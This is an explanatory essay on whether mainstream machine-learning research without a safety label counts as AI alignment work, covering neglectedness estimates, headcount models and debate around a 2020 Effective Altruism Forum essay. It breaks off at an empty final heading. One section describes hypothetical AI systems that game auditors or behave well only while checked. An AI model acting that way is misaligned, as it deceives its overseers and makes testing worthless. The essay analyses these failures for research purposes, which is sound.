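# Does mainstream machine-learning research without a safety label count as alignment work?

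## What is being counted, and why the count matters

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people responsible for it want. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. Many people in that field describe it as very small, and career advisers have cited its size as a reason for newcomers to join. Estimates of its size depend on what is counted. Staff counts at dedicated safety organisations come to roughly a thousand. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted publications instead. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 AI safety articles released between 2018 and 2023.

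Part of the gap arises because one figure counts articles over six years and the other counts people in a single year. But at one article per researcher per year (an invented rate, for scale only), 45,000 articles would still be the work of 7,500 people. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from different definitions of safety research. Many academics work on the reliability or fairness of machine learning and never mention alignment. Their output is unlabelled work, meaning research published without any stated safety or alignment purpose that may still bear on an alignment problem. Labelled work is research that its authors, funders or institutions present as AI safety or alignment. Some people argue that tallies make the field look smaller than it is by leaving out unlabelled work. Others reply that this work aims at different failures and adds little.

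### Alignment, safety and existential safety

People often use "AI safety", "existential safety" and "alignment" as near-synonyms. Critch, who co-wrote the 2020 research survey *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, thinks this is a mistake. He uses "AI safety" to mean getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, whether the system is a self-driving car or a superintelligent machine. Existential safety is the extreme case, preventing AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. Alignment concerns the relation between a system and the person or institution it serves. Critch notes that some people define it by what the system tries to do and others by what it succeeds in doing. The definition above is based on what the system tries to do, so a system that has the right aims but makes mistakes is aligned but may not be safe.

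Alignment also doesn't guarantee existential safety. Critch worries that researchers mostly study one person with one AI system, while the gravest dangers may arise among many institutions running many systems, each obedient to its owner. And alignment may be only a small part of the work labelled as safety. In the online post *PSA*, Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) claim that almost nobody is working on alignment. They use the word in an ambitious sense, distinct from making current models behave well, though they grant that some of that work might help with the harder problem.

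### Five areas of mostly unlabelled research

Robustness research tries to keep a system working when its inputs differ from its training data, either because the world has changed or because someone has tampered with the inputs. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift, as when a driving system trained in dry weather has to drive in snow.

Researchers who study uncertainty try to make a system report how likely it is to be wrong. If a model gives an 80% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about eighty of them. A model with that property can pass a case to a person when its confidence is low.

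Explainability research tries to help people understand why a system produced a particular output. A typical method marks the regions of a photograph, or the entries in a loan application, that most affected the result.

Fairness researchers try to find and reduce unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. For example, a hiring model might reject qualified women more often than qualified men. Choosing what to equalise is much of the difficulty, because equal acceptance rates and equal error rates usually conflict when the groups differ in other respects.

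Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, an exact statement of what the system should or should not do. For an image classifier, the proof might show that altering a given picture by less than a set amount cannot change the label.

### Why the size of a field guides choices

Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. People use it to estimate what one more researcher would add. The best-known version comes from a careers charity, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which breaks the good done by one extra person into three factors:

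good done per extra person = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra person)

80,000 Hours calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness depends only on how many people already work in the field. A newcomer adds 10% to the resources of a field of ten, but 0.1% to those of a field of a thousand.

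This reasoning relies on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so the remaining ones are less valuable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective. Governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is unlikely to find a top opportunity there.

Headcounts strongly affect such comparisons. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, two points stand for a factor of ten, so a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, one with 1,000 scores 6 and one with 10,000 scores 4. The scale allows neglectedness to vary over six orders of magnitude and solvability over only four. In practice solvability may vary even less. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates a spread of two or three orders of magnitude among problems that people choose to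 analyse. A tenfold error in the headcount could therefore outweigh a real difference in solvability between two problems.

Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, separates three meanings of "neglectedness": that promising work remains for new resources to fund, that one cares about the problem more than society does, and that few people or dollars are going to it now. Donors and job-seekers need to know whether promising work remains, but people tend to use a headcount instead because it is easier to find.

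### The arithmetic of a missed thousand

Suppose that progress on a problem is *P* = *k* ln *R*, where *R* is the total effort so far and *k* is a constant that reflects how readily the problem yields. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount, *k* ln 2 or about 0.69*k*, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one more unit of effort is the slope of the curve:

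d*P*/d*R* = *k*/*R*

With a tally of 1,000 full-time researchers, one more person appears to add *k*/1,000. If the tally leaves out people whose work is equivalent to that of another 1,000, the true *R* is 2,000 and the newcomer adds *k*/2,000, so the incomplete tally doubles the apparent value of joining.

The count depends heavily on what "equivalent" means. Nobody in this debate claims that an average paper on fairness does as much for alignment as a paper written for that purpose, so unlabelled work is usually discounted by some fraction relative to work aimed at alignment. The missing thousand could be 5,000 people at a discount of 80%, 20,000 at 95%, or 100,000 at 99%. Publication records give a rough estimate of the number of people, but the discount is mostly judgement, and it affects the answer just as much.

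Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many dissimilar problems, using "law" in the loose sense of Moore's law. He points to new drug approvals in the United States, which have risen roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially, as expected under logarithmic returns. He also cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who in 1978 inferred logarithmic returns from the steady pace of first-rate scientific discoveries under exponentially growing resources. The fit is worst at the beginning and end of a field's life. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square root in young ones. If alignment is young in this sense, missing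 half the effort overstates the value of joining by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 implied by logarithmic returns.

The direction of the effect is in doubt as well as its size. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether charitable and research causes show diminishing returns at all. If returns increase over some range, then a bigger field is a better one to join, and an undercount makes it look worse than it is. 80,000 Hours considers this and still takes diminishing returns to be the norm. The essay's second objection seems harder to dismiss. If other funders share one's values and are well informed, they will already have moved money to wherever it does most good, so a problem they leave alone may be one on which little can be done.

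80,000 Hours also has an answer to the charge of undercounting. It usually counts only direct effort, by groups consciously focused on the problem, and leaves out what it calls indirect effort. For example, few researchers set out to prevent the causes of ageing, but 80,000 Hours thinks most progress has probably come from the rest of biomedical research. It argues that leaving out that work need not distort the result, because the solvability score will be lower to compensate.

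The formula confirms this. Let *L* be labelled effort and *U* the labelled equivalent of the unlabelled effort. Counting only *L* gives a neglectedness of 1/*L*, but a small proportional rise in *L* produces progress at a rate of *kL*/(*L* + *U*), because *L* is only part of the total. The product of the two is *k*/(*L* + *U*), the correct figure. If *L* and *U* are both 1,000, counting only *L* doubles neglectedness and halves solvability, so the errors cancel.

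They cancel only if whoever scores solvability accounts for the unlabelled work. Someone who uses a narrow headcount and then guesses solvability as though those people were the whole field gets the doubled figure. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* observed that 80,000 Hours' solvability scores were nearly constant across problems. This is weak evidence that nobody had made the correction, since the problems may really have been similarly solvable.

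80,000 Hours warns that a problem's scale and neglectedness must be assessed using the same definition of the problem. An advocate who cites the stakes of existential safety but counts only the people working on alignment leaves out everyone who works on existential safety by other means, which makes the cause look more promising than it is.

### Four tests for inclusion

Counting alignment work requires a rule for what to include. Four rules are in common use, based on the author's motive, the institution or funder behind the work, the keywords in the text, and the technical content. These rules can classify the same paper differently.

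In a hypothetical case, two doctoral students at a teaching hospital have a neural network trained to read adults' chest X-rays, and they worry that it will give confident but worthless answers about children. They measure how far the network's internal representation of each new image lies from those of the training images, and send any image beyond a set distance to a radiologist. A health ministry funds the work. Their paper's abstract uses the phrases "distribution shift" and "reliable diagnosis", but not "AI safety" or "alignment".

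| Test | What the counter checks | Does the X-ray paper count? | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Why the authors did the work | No: they wanted fewer misdiagnoses | One student took up the topic out of concern about advanced AI |
| Institution or funder | Who employed or paid them | No: a hospital and a health ministry | A safety foundation paid part of one salary |
| Keywords | Which terms appear in the text | Yes, if the list includes "distribution shift" | A list limited to "AI safety" and "alignment" |
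| Technical content | What problem the method addresses | Yes, under a broad definition of safety | A definition limited to misaligned or highly capable systems |

None of these reversals would change a word of the paper's method or results.

Published tallies have used all four tests, sometimes in combination. The researcher Seb Farquhar used motive in a 2018 estimate of spending, which left out anyone working on verification, transparency and the like "for other reasons", as quoted in the 2020 essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of the problem, was similarly strict and counted only people working directly on safety, though it noted that others do "lots of relevant work". Motive is the hardest of the four to check from outside, because a student who cares about alignment has little reason to mention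 it in, for example, a radiology journal.

ETO used both content and keywords. Its analysts first marked articles by hand against a written definition, which covers robustness, explainability, bias and verification. Its developers then wrote automatic rules, many based on keywords, and used the rules' output to train a classifier that sorted the remaining articles. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count, used only content. It used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences by title and abstract, and it put reliability and explainability in a separate class from AI safety. The X-ray paper would probably be counted under ETO's definition but not under the other, although both counts depend on what a paper is about.

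The 2026 count also shows how much the result can depend on whether papers are selected by content or by institution. It checked 954 of that year's safety papers for a link to a known safety organisation or funder and found a link in only 150 of them. That figure is given as a lower bound, because the check is estimated to have missed about a tenth of affiliations. Even so, selecting by institution would have excluded most of the papers that the content test included.

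### Three questions inside "does it count?"

People who disagree about the X-ray paper may be answering different questions, such as whether it is relevant to alignment, how much it contributes, or whether more work like it would be useful now.

Relevance requires only that the result could help with some alignment problem, and this one plausibly could. An AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer might use the same distance measure to stop and call a person when its situation looks unlike anything in its training. That would be transfer, the use of a result from one problem or system to make progress on another.

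Papers contribute to different degrees, and the discount is an attempt to quantify this. The students' paper could be relevant and still contribute almost nothing. Their method might work on X-rays but fail on an agent's far more varied inputs. It might also work perfectly but miss the dangerous case, if the agent does the wrong thing in a familiar situation.

Whether more such work would be useful now depends heavily on what other people will do anyway. Critch scores research areas separately for helpfulness to existential safety and for neglect, and calls all the scores entirely subjective. He gives robustness to unfamiliar inputs 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. Its neglect score falls from 5 out of 10 in 2015 to 3 in 2020 and a forecast of 1 in 2030, because companies cannot sell products that break outside the laboratory and will pay for the research themselves. Someone who believes, unlike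 Critch, that robustness research has done a great deal for safety could still advise a newcomer to work on something else.

The formula *k*/*R* cannot express that advice, because it treats all effort as interchangeable once discounted. It gives the value of one more average unit of effort, but a newcomer has to choose a particular kind of work.

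## The case that safety tallies undercount

In July 2020 a doctoral student writing as "technicalities" posted *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists try to work out where money and labour do the most good, and many had chosen AI safety partly because so few people seemed to work on it. Small headcounts had helped persuade technicalities too, but technicalities now thought the counts were too low because they left out research by people outside the movement. The essay tries to estimate how much was left out, and its main claim is that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least on the same order as the whole field labelled AI safety.

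### Four early tallies

The essay opens with four estimates of the field's size. In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that any company with a building along the highway into a city had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety, even though that company might be planning a publicity campaign for a razor blade. Robert Wiblin, in a 2017 profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on it. Farquhar put annual spending at $9.09 million. In 2019 80,000 Hours put the figure at less than $50 million a year, in a sentence that also covered work on catastrophic biological risks.

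Farquhar's estimate comes from a February 2017 post and is a forecast for that year, although the essay dates it to 2018. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a copy of the post, lists spending of $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. Wiblin also gives $9 million for 2017, but he probably took the number from Farquhar, in which case the two are a single estimate.

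Farquhar's total covered organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. That field was tiny. The largest research group in his data, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. He thought Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

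Farquhar seems to have left verification and transparency work out of his spending total because he lacked data on it. In the copy at AI Impacts, he wrote that mainstream computer science of this kind might prove relevant, but that its relevance was much harder to assess and its budgets harder to find. Quoting the total without that caveat makes it look like all the money spent on the problem.

### From today's systems to AGI

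The author calls the work that such tallies do count "EA safety". It includes work by dedicated institutes, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers, so it roughly matches labelled work. Perhaps a third of it happens at universities, and the author counts that third only as labelled work to avoid counting it twice. In the essay, "AI safety" means anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

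The argument runs as follows:

1. The labelled field is small, even beside a single academic subfield.
2. Research that makes AI more capable overlaps with research that makes existing systems safe.
3. Research that makes existing systems safe overlaps with research on the safety of AGI.
4. So AI safety is less neglected than the four figures imply.
5. On present trends academics will do more safety work over time, and will eventually dwarf the labelled field.

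The overlap between capabilities research and research on the safety of existing systems is fairly easy to accept. If noise can reliably break a system, the system is both less useful and less safe, so fixing it is both capabilities and safety research. Most AI researchers work on capabilities, so even a slight overlap would add many people to the safety tally.

People disagree much more about whether making existing systems safe helps with AGI. The author calls the use of existing systems as stand-ins for AGI "mid-term safety", and proposes a weak and a very weak hypothesis about it. The weak form is that "at least some work on current systems will transfer to AGI alignment". The very weak form is that some of this work will probably help in some way, even if no technique transfers directly. For example, researchers might use today's systems as tools for aligning later ones, or the work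 might help build the field or persuade sceptics. The author found it useful to show doubtful specialists Victoria Krakovna's list of "specification gaming", cases in which a system satisfied the letter of its goal but defeated the purpose.

The weak form is plausible only if AGI turns out to resemble present systems. technicalities borrows the idea of "prepotent" AI from Critch and his co-author David Krueger, meaning AI so advanced that nobody could stop it, whether or not it matches human ability. In 2020, some kinds of system were still improving steadily as developers made them larger. If they kept improving, they might become prepotent, and research on their smaller predecessors would then be relevant to existential safety.

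The author also names eight researchers who seem to hold the weak form, among them Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, but admits guessing this from their public statements and choices of work. As further support, the author had written that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 concerned current kinds of machine learning. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments that researchers there had mostly found those problems too intractable to focus on heavily, and the author flagged the mistake in the text.

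Even so, the weak form is hard to deny, because a single useful result would make it true. For the same reason, it cannot show that tallies undercount by much. That would require knowing how much work transfers, and "at least some" could mean almost none. The very weak form is even easier to satisfy and covers more work. Under it, a paper that contributes nothing technical to alignment could count by winning over one sceptical professor.

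### The model

The author starts from a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. Few of them do anything relevant to AGI, so the essay applies a filter:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

SR is the safety-relevant share of academic AI research. The other terms are shares as well:

- C is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
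- CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the safety of AGI.

The first product covers people who work on capabilities and contribute to safety along the way, and the second covers people who work directly on short-term safety. The author's inputs are in an online spreadsheet, with a warning that the averages it produces "are not to be trusted".

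The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 80% discount. With 90,000 academics, C at 0.9, S at 0.05, CS at 0.05 and SL at 0.1, 81,000 people work on capabilities. Of these, 4,050 do work that overlaps with short-term safety, and 405 of those also help with AGI. Another 4,500 people work on short-term safety directly, and 450 of them help with AGI. The total is 855. The author assumes that this work is 80% less effective per unit than work aimed explicitly at AGI, so the 855 people are equivalent to 171 labelled researchers.

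SL appears in both products, so it factors out:

SR = SL × (C × CS + S)

With these inputs the bracket comes to 0.095, or 8,550 people. The result is proportional to SL, so if SL is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the 855 people become about 86, or 17 after the discount.

The other inputs matter less. Moving from 84,000 academics to 103,000 raises the final figure only from 160 to 196. Doubling either CS or S raises it by about half, since each affects only one of the two products. The discount matters a great deal. The author set it at 80% "for the sake of argument" and meant it to be severe. One commenter, Vojta Kovařík, thought that working on a relevant topic without the right motive might reduce the value by only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, expected the true discount to exceed 80%.

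The table shows how many labelled researchers the academics would be worth under different assumptions, with the other illustrative inputs unchanged.

| SL | 10% discount | 80% discount | 98% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,309 | 513 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 770 | 171 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 77 | 17 | 2 |

The figure of 17 appears twice because someone who thinks 10% of short-term safety work is relevant and discounts it by 98% gets the same result as someone who thinks 1% is relevant and discounts it by 80%. This makes it easy to count the same objection twice. A critic might set SL very low because academics aren't trying to solve alignment, then raise the discount for the same reason. The essay isn't entirely clear on this point either. Its author relied on the overlap terms to capture the difference that trying to solve the problem makes, but conceded that they might not be suited to it.

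The case for a heavy discount includes several familiar complaints about universities. Academics lose time to paperwork, their careers reward frequent publication and conformity, and they tend to publish everything, even results that might be dangerous. Alignment may also be "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers haven't yet agreed on its basic questions and methods, and ordinary academic science may do badly in such a field. On the other hand, the author thinks that universities have many more senior people who can train juniors, influence over students and policy, and access to government money. The author leaves these advantages out of the model to keep the estimate low. These points are reasonable, but they don't help much in choosing between a discount of 80% and, say, 95%.

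### Is 171 a large number?

The author collected several overlapping counts of people in the labelled safety field. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, and the author knew of 37 who worked on the subject full-time. An annual review of the literature for 2019 covered about 110 researchers. A mailing group run by 80,000 Hours had 400 members, nearly all junior. A longer list had 778 names, but many were of people who were inactive or worked on other existential risks.

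The labelled field has about 100 researchers, so the headline claim would hold if academics contributed the equivalent of 171 labelled researchers, but not if they contributed the equivalent of 17. With the illustrative inputs and the 80% discount, academics would match the labelled field if SL were about 0.06. The claim therefore depends on whether roughly 6% of research on the safety of existing systems also helps with AGI. The essay has no measurement that could distinguish 6% from 1%. It lists some academic results with implications for alignment, which are a good reason to think that SL isn't zero but little help in estimating its size.

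This also affects the author's description of the estimate as a lower bound. The estimate is conservative in leaving out industry research, every academic field except computer science, and the university institutes best known for safety. But these omissions make it a lower bound only if SL and the discount are also set low enough. The author acknowledges that short-term and long-term safety might be separate classes of problem, with work on one having a negligible effect on the other. In that case the relevant share would be close to zero, however many academics there were.

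A headcount can also be high when a field lacks an essential part, because the formula adds everyone together. One commenter pointed out that neglecting one area does little harm if another can substitute for it, but that alignment and robustness are probably both necessary. If so, ten thousand people working on robustness couldn't make up for having no one working on alignment. The author replied that the essay wasn't meant to suggest that direct work was unnecessary.

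### Whether the priority changes

The author argues that the field is bigger than people think, but that this probably doesn't change the priority of AI safety as a cause. Even the larger field is extremely small relative to investment in AI capabilities, and highly neglected relative to its importance.

Wiblin estimated in 2017 that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up machine intelligence as on making it safe. A ratio like that may show that the problem is urgent, but not how much one more safety researcher would add.

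80,000 Hours' scoring scale gives a better reason for the same conclusion. Wiblin scored AI safety at 15 for scale, 4 for solvability and 8 for neglectedness, which corresponds to 100 full-time staff. Adding the equivalent of 171 people makes the field 2.7 times as large but lowers the neglectedness score by only 0.9. Adding 17 people lowers it by about 0.1. Even if all short-term safety work helped with AGI, so that SL was 1, the academics would count as 1,710 labelled researchers and the score would fall by about 2.5 points out of a total of 27. A factor of 2.7 is still a real loss to someone choosing a career, but it would change the ranking only if another cause were already close behind.

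The author expects the argument to matter more for choices within AI safety. Someone who accepts it might put more effort into making AGI alignment a respectable academic subject. A large and credible academic field could also draw researchers away from capabilities research, which the author thinks would otherwise be very hard to reduce. This advice depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Someone who expects it soon shouldn't spend years building an academic career, but someone who expects it in a century can think universities are very inefficient and still expect them to contribute substantially.

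The essay has other caveats. Intellectual progress doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people working on a problem, and some universities suit safety work better than others. Academic alignment research might also do harm if people with short-term interests crowded out those concerned with the long term. The author, a doctoral student, declared a conflict of interest in arguing that academics matter.

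### Do other causes have the same problem?

In a comment on the essay, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed with its central point but doubted that it would change many rankings. Most of the problems that 80,000 Hours recommends also benefit from work aimed at something else. Correcting for this spillover should lower AI safety relative to another cause only if AI safety receives more of it.

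Another commenter gave the example of animal welfare. Many academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on whether animals are sentient or how farms should treat them. But it would be odd to conclude from this that animal welfare is not neglected.

Todd expected the correction for spillover to be proportionally larger for causes that appear very small. In the illustrative figures, an extra 171 people would nearly triple a field of 100 but add less than 2% to a field of 10,000. The correction can therefore change which fields look most neglected, whereas if spillover were always a fixed multiple of direct effort, correcting for it would leave the order of fields unchanged. Todd thought that after the correction AI safety probably looked less neglected relative to climate change, but maybe not relative to global priorities research, the study of which problems deserve most attention.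 He added that extremely neglected causes are generally less promising than they first seem.

After reviewing the responses, the author accepted that a uniform effect would not change the ranking of causes. But the author thought the absolute amount of work still mattered, because people already working on safety need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming.

This seems right, and it doesn't conflict with what Todd said. For a donor choosing between AI safety and climate change, an error that affects both causes equally doesn't change the comparison. But the head of a small safety institute has already chosen the cause. If a thousand academics are about to take up robustness anyway, the institute should probably put its few researchers on something else, whatever is happening in climate research.

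### Work inside companies

The essay counts only academics. The author used figures from the AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, to estimate that commercial AI research produces about a tenth as many papers as academic research, and left it out because it wasn't needed for a lower bound.

A commenter who was helping to introduce AI models into hospital radiology clinics thought such tallies missed a great deal. His team had found distribution shift to be a huge problem, and had to build additional models to pick out anomalous images and check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. This is similar to the students' work in the hypothetical X-ray paper, but a team like his has little need to write a paper. Counting publications or academics would leave out both the team and its work.

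In his view, every major company trying to deploy machine learning was struggling with similar faults and had a strong commercial reason to fix them. He also mentioned pressure from European data-protection law to make models explainable, and the embarrassment that offensive outputs had caused Google and Microsoft. He even said that much of the work at Anthropic and Redwood Research, two organisations known for labelled work, seemed "very un-neglected". The author agreed that industry was the more significant contributor, and asked whether he knew the size and quality of the unpublished part. Without that information, his point shows that the count is too low, but not by how much.

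Commercial incentives also support the forecast that mainstream researchers will eventually dwarf the labelled field. The author expected companies to have more reason to solve problems resembling those of AGI safety as their systems became more capable, and noted that legal liability already discourages harms short of an existential catastrophe, such as a missed tumour that a hospital could sue over. The author was less sure that the incentive would grow in proportion to the largest risks, since nobody would be left to sue over human extinction. Another commenter strongly agreed with the forecast provided that it included industry, since companies might do the work without academics. The author also warned that announcing victory early could discourage investment and make the forecast wrong.

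### Later counts and the author's second thoughts

Later counts have mostly continued to leave out unlabelled work. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 full-time equivalents to 400. The post links to the 2020 essay, so Hilton presumably chose the word "directly" in the title deliberately. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, first posted in 2023, also links to the essay. One of its funding tables totals $189 million and lists academia only as "Considered separately". Both labels make clear what the number covers, which is an improvement on a bare claim that fewer than 100 people are working on AI safety.

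The author later said of the essay that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", but offered no new numbers. The author had used headcounts because they were relatively easy to obtain, and agreed that weighing contributions by their value would be clearly better. The author also said that the model could become extremely useful if anyone replaced the headcount with a measure of productivity on the real problem ("Any proxy at all"). Calling the argument sound is fair for the modest conclusion that tallies omit some useful academic work. It is too generous for the headline claim, because "on the same order" describes a quantity and only the numbers support it.

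## The case that work aimed elsewhere adds little

Buck Shlegeris, commenting on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, gave about a 30% chance that its author was roughly right about how much labelled and unlabelled work contribute. He wanted a discount above the essay's 80% because he thought that alignment probably needs "really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else probably won't help much with some of its core problems. He would much rather have had the dedicated researchers' contributions from the previous ten years than everyone else's.

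### What a 70% share implies

Shlegeris also suggested another way to find the discount. Instead of guessing what one academic is worth, one can estimate what each group has contributed in total and work backwards. He thought that dedicated researchers did something like 70% of the work, weighted by its value, which leaves 30% for everyone else. The value of one unlabelled researcher, measured in dedicated researchers, is then:

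(unlabelled share ÷ dedicated share) × (dedicated headcount ÷ unlabelled headcount)

With the illustrative figures of 100 dedicated researchers and 855 unlabelled ones, this is (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (100 ÷ 855), or about 0.05, so each unlabelled researcher contributes about 5% as much as a dedicated one.

The 95% depends on the figure of 855, which came from invented inputs, but the total of 43 does not. If 100 people did 70% of the work, the remaining 30% equals the work of 43 such people, however many people did it. If only 86 academics did anything relevant, each did half as much as a dedicated researcher, and the total is still 43. Shlegeris's method is less prone to double counting than the essay's model because nobody has to guess separately how many academics are relevant and how useful each one is.

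| Dedicated researchers' share of the value | Unlabelled work, in dedicated researchers | Discount if 855 people did it |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 171 | 80% |
| 50% | 100 | 88% |
| 70% | 43 | 95% |
| 90% | 11 | 99% |

With these headcounts, the essay's 80% discount implies that dedicated researchers did only 37% of the valuable work. Shlegeris's estimate makes the academic contribution a quarter as large, or about 43% of the dedicated researchers' contribution. Some people would still call that "on the same order". Counting it would lower the neglectedness score by about 0.3 points on 80,000 Hours' scale.

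The evidence for the 70% figure is thin. The essay's author listed some academic results with implications for alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour. Shlegeris counted nine results on the list, spanning two decades. He pointed out that the author had also named two results from 2019 alone that were labelled as safety work and seemed more important, which fitted badly with the claim about academics' productivity. The author replied that the nine were only examples found by chance, and that a specialist could presumably find many more. That's a fair answer, but neither of them has a proper count.

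Credit is also hard to divide. The author's list includes adversarial training, a mainstream technique used in "debate", a proposal labelled as safety work in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. If debate solved part of alignment but couldn't have worked without adversarial training, removing either contribution would lose the whole result, so the researchers behind each could claim all the credit. A 70% share therefore has no exact meaning until someone chooses a rule for dividing credit.

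### Why a large neighbouring field may not help

The commenter who compared AI safety with animal welfare largely agreed with Shlegeris. A zoologist who shows that fish feel pain has helped animal welfare. But if the field is short of people to negotiate with fish farms, a thousand more zoologists won't fix that. The commenter suspected something similar about alignment, and would have been surprised if most of the research areas in the essay mattered much for aligning AGI.

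The comparison probably makes unlabelled work look less useful than it is, because zoology and campaigning are different occupations, whereas a laboratory that studies robustness could take up an alignment question without changing its staff or equipment. 80,000 Hours' example of ageing supports the opposite conclusion, since most progress there has probably come from biomedical research with other aims. Alignment could resemble either case, depending on whether mainstream researchers already meet its unsolved problems in their own work.

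A third commenter on the essay expected the discount to grow over time, because a growing field also branches, and topics outside its main interests receive a shrinking share of attention. For example, if a field grows from 10,000 researchers on 10 topics to 100,000 researchers on 200 topics, the average topic goes from 1,000 researchers to 500. This commenter thought that mainstream work, especially on foundations, had helped alignment significantly, but that such help would become sparser unless alignment became one of the field's main interests. If so, growth in machine learning alone is not enough to support the essay's forecast that academics will eventually dwarf the labelled field.

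### Errors and wrong goals

Mainstream research and alignment may also deal with different kinds of failure. Most mainstream work reduces errors of competence, where the system does roughly what its developers want but gets some cases wrong, like a classifier that misreads a blurred X-ray. People who worry about alignment mostly fear a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to buy its supplies, and auditors score each purchase during training. The agent ends up misreading invoices in unfamiliar layouts, and it has learned to please the auditors rather than get good value. Robustness research can fix the misreading, but the agent would still try to please the auditors, because a purchase that pleases them is a success by the company's own measure. This second fault might get worse, since a more competent agent can write more persuasive justifications.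 Researchers have separated these two kinds of fault, lost skill and a wrong goal, in an experiment.

Wrong goals are also harder to test for. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent tests that resemble the conditions of use, its true failure rate is very likely below 0.1%. But if a capable system with the wrong goal can tell when people are checking, and expects them to correct any misbehaviour, it has a reason to behave well until they stop checking. The 3,000 passes would then be weak evidence about what it does unobserved.

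If errors of competence are fully separate from the failures that could cause extinction, even a very large amount of mainstream work on those errors adds nothing to existential safety. For example, 99 of every 100 observed failures might be errors of competence, with the whole danger of extinction in the remaining one. Research that removed 90% of the competence errors would then cut observed failures by about 89% but leave the danger of extinction unchanged.

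Some people argue more broadly that present systems are the wrong thing to study. PabloAMC urged people in the field to make it a respected academic subject in *The role of academia in AI Safety* (2022). Simon Skade objected in a comment that AGI would probably be quite different from current machine learning, so work on aligning current systems wouldn't be that useful. He thought the field needed breakthroughs from a few exceptional people more than small advances from many good ones. PabloAMC replied that this argument would also count against prominent research that is labelled as safety work, such as Chris Olah's studies of the internal workings of neural networks.

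If today's systems are too unlike AGI, labelled and unlabelled work on them should both lose value, and the discount on unlabelled work relative to labelled work needn't change. Some people accept that much labelled work misses the problem. Nguyen and peterbarnett claimed in 2026 that almost nobody is working on alignment in their ambitious sense, which suggests that the usual counts of alignment researchers are too high even before academics are included.

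The argument from failure regimes avoids this difficulty because it depends on which fault a researcher is trying to fix. It is weaker in assuming that ordinary developers seldom have to deal with wrong goals. In a passage quoted in the comments on the 2020 essay, Ben Garfinkel describes a house-cleaning robot trained to minimise dust. It might throw out valuable objects because they were dusty, or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want that robot at home, so its makers would need to solve an alignment problem before they could sell it. Garfinkel thought that people in AI safety were developing the necessary techniques, but a robot company would have its own reasons to work on them.

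His example involves a wrong goal that causes obvious damage. A robot that had learned to remove dust only where its owner looks might sell well, so its makers would have less reason to investigate. The essay's author added that methods good enough for weak systems might give only weak alignment. The argument from failure regimes therefore supports discounting research on errors very heavily when the worry is hidden wrong goals, but much less for alignment as a whole, because some wrong goals are visible and commercially costly.

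Another commenter suggested that unlabelled work may do harm. The commenter judged research by whether it advances safety faster than capabilities, and thought that almost all labelled work favoured safety, while most mainstream work was neutral or favoured capabilities. If a robustness result brought AGI two months closer and a solution to alignment only one month closer, it would do net harm, so even discounting its value by 100% would be too generous. The commenter asked for counterexamples, though, and had moved somewhat towards the essay's position. Garfinkel has noted that alignment researchers' work on designing rewards can also make systems more capable, so a safety label doesn't guarantee that work favours safety.

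### Working without the motive

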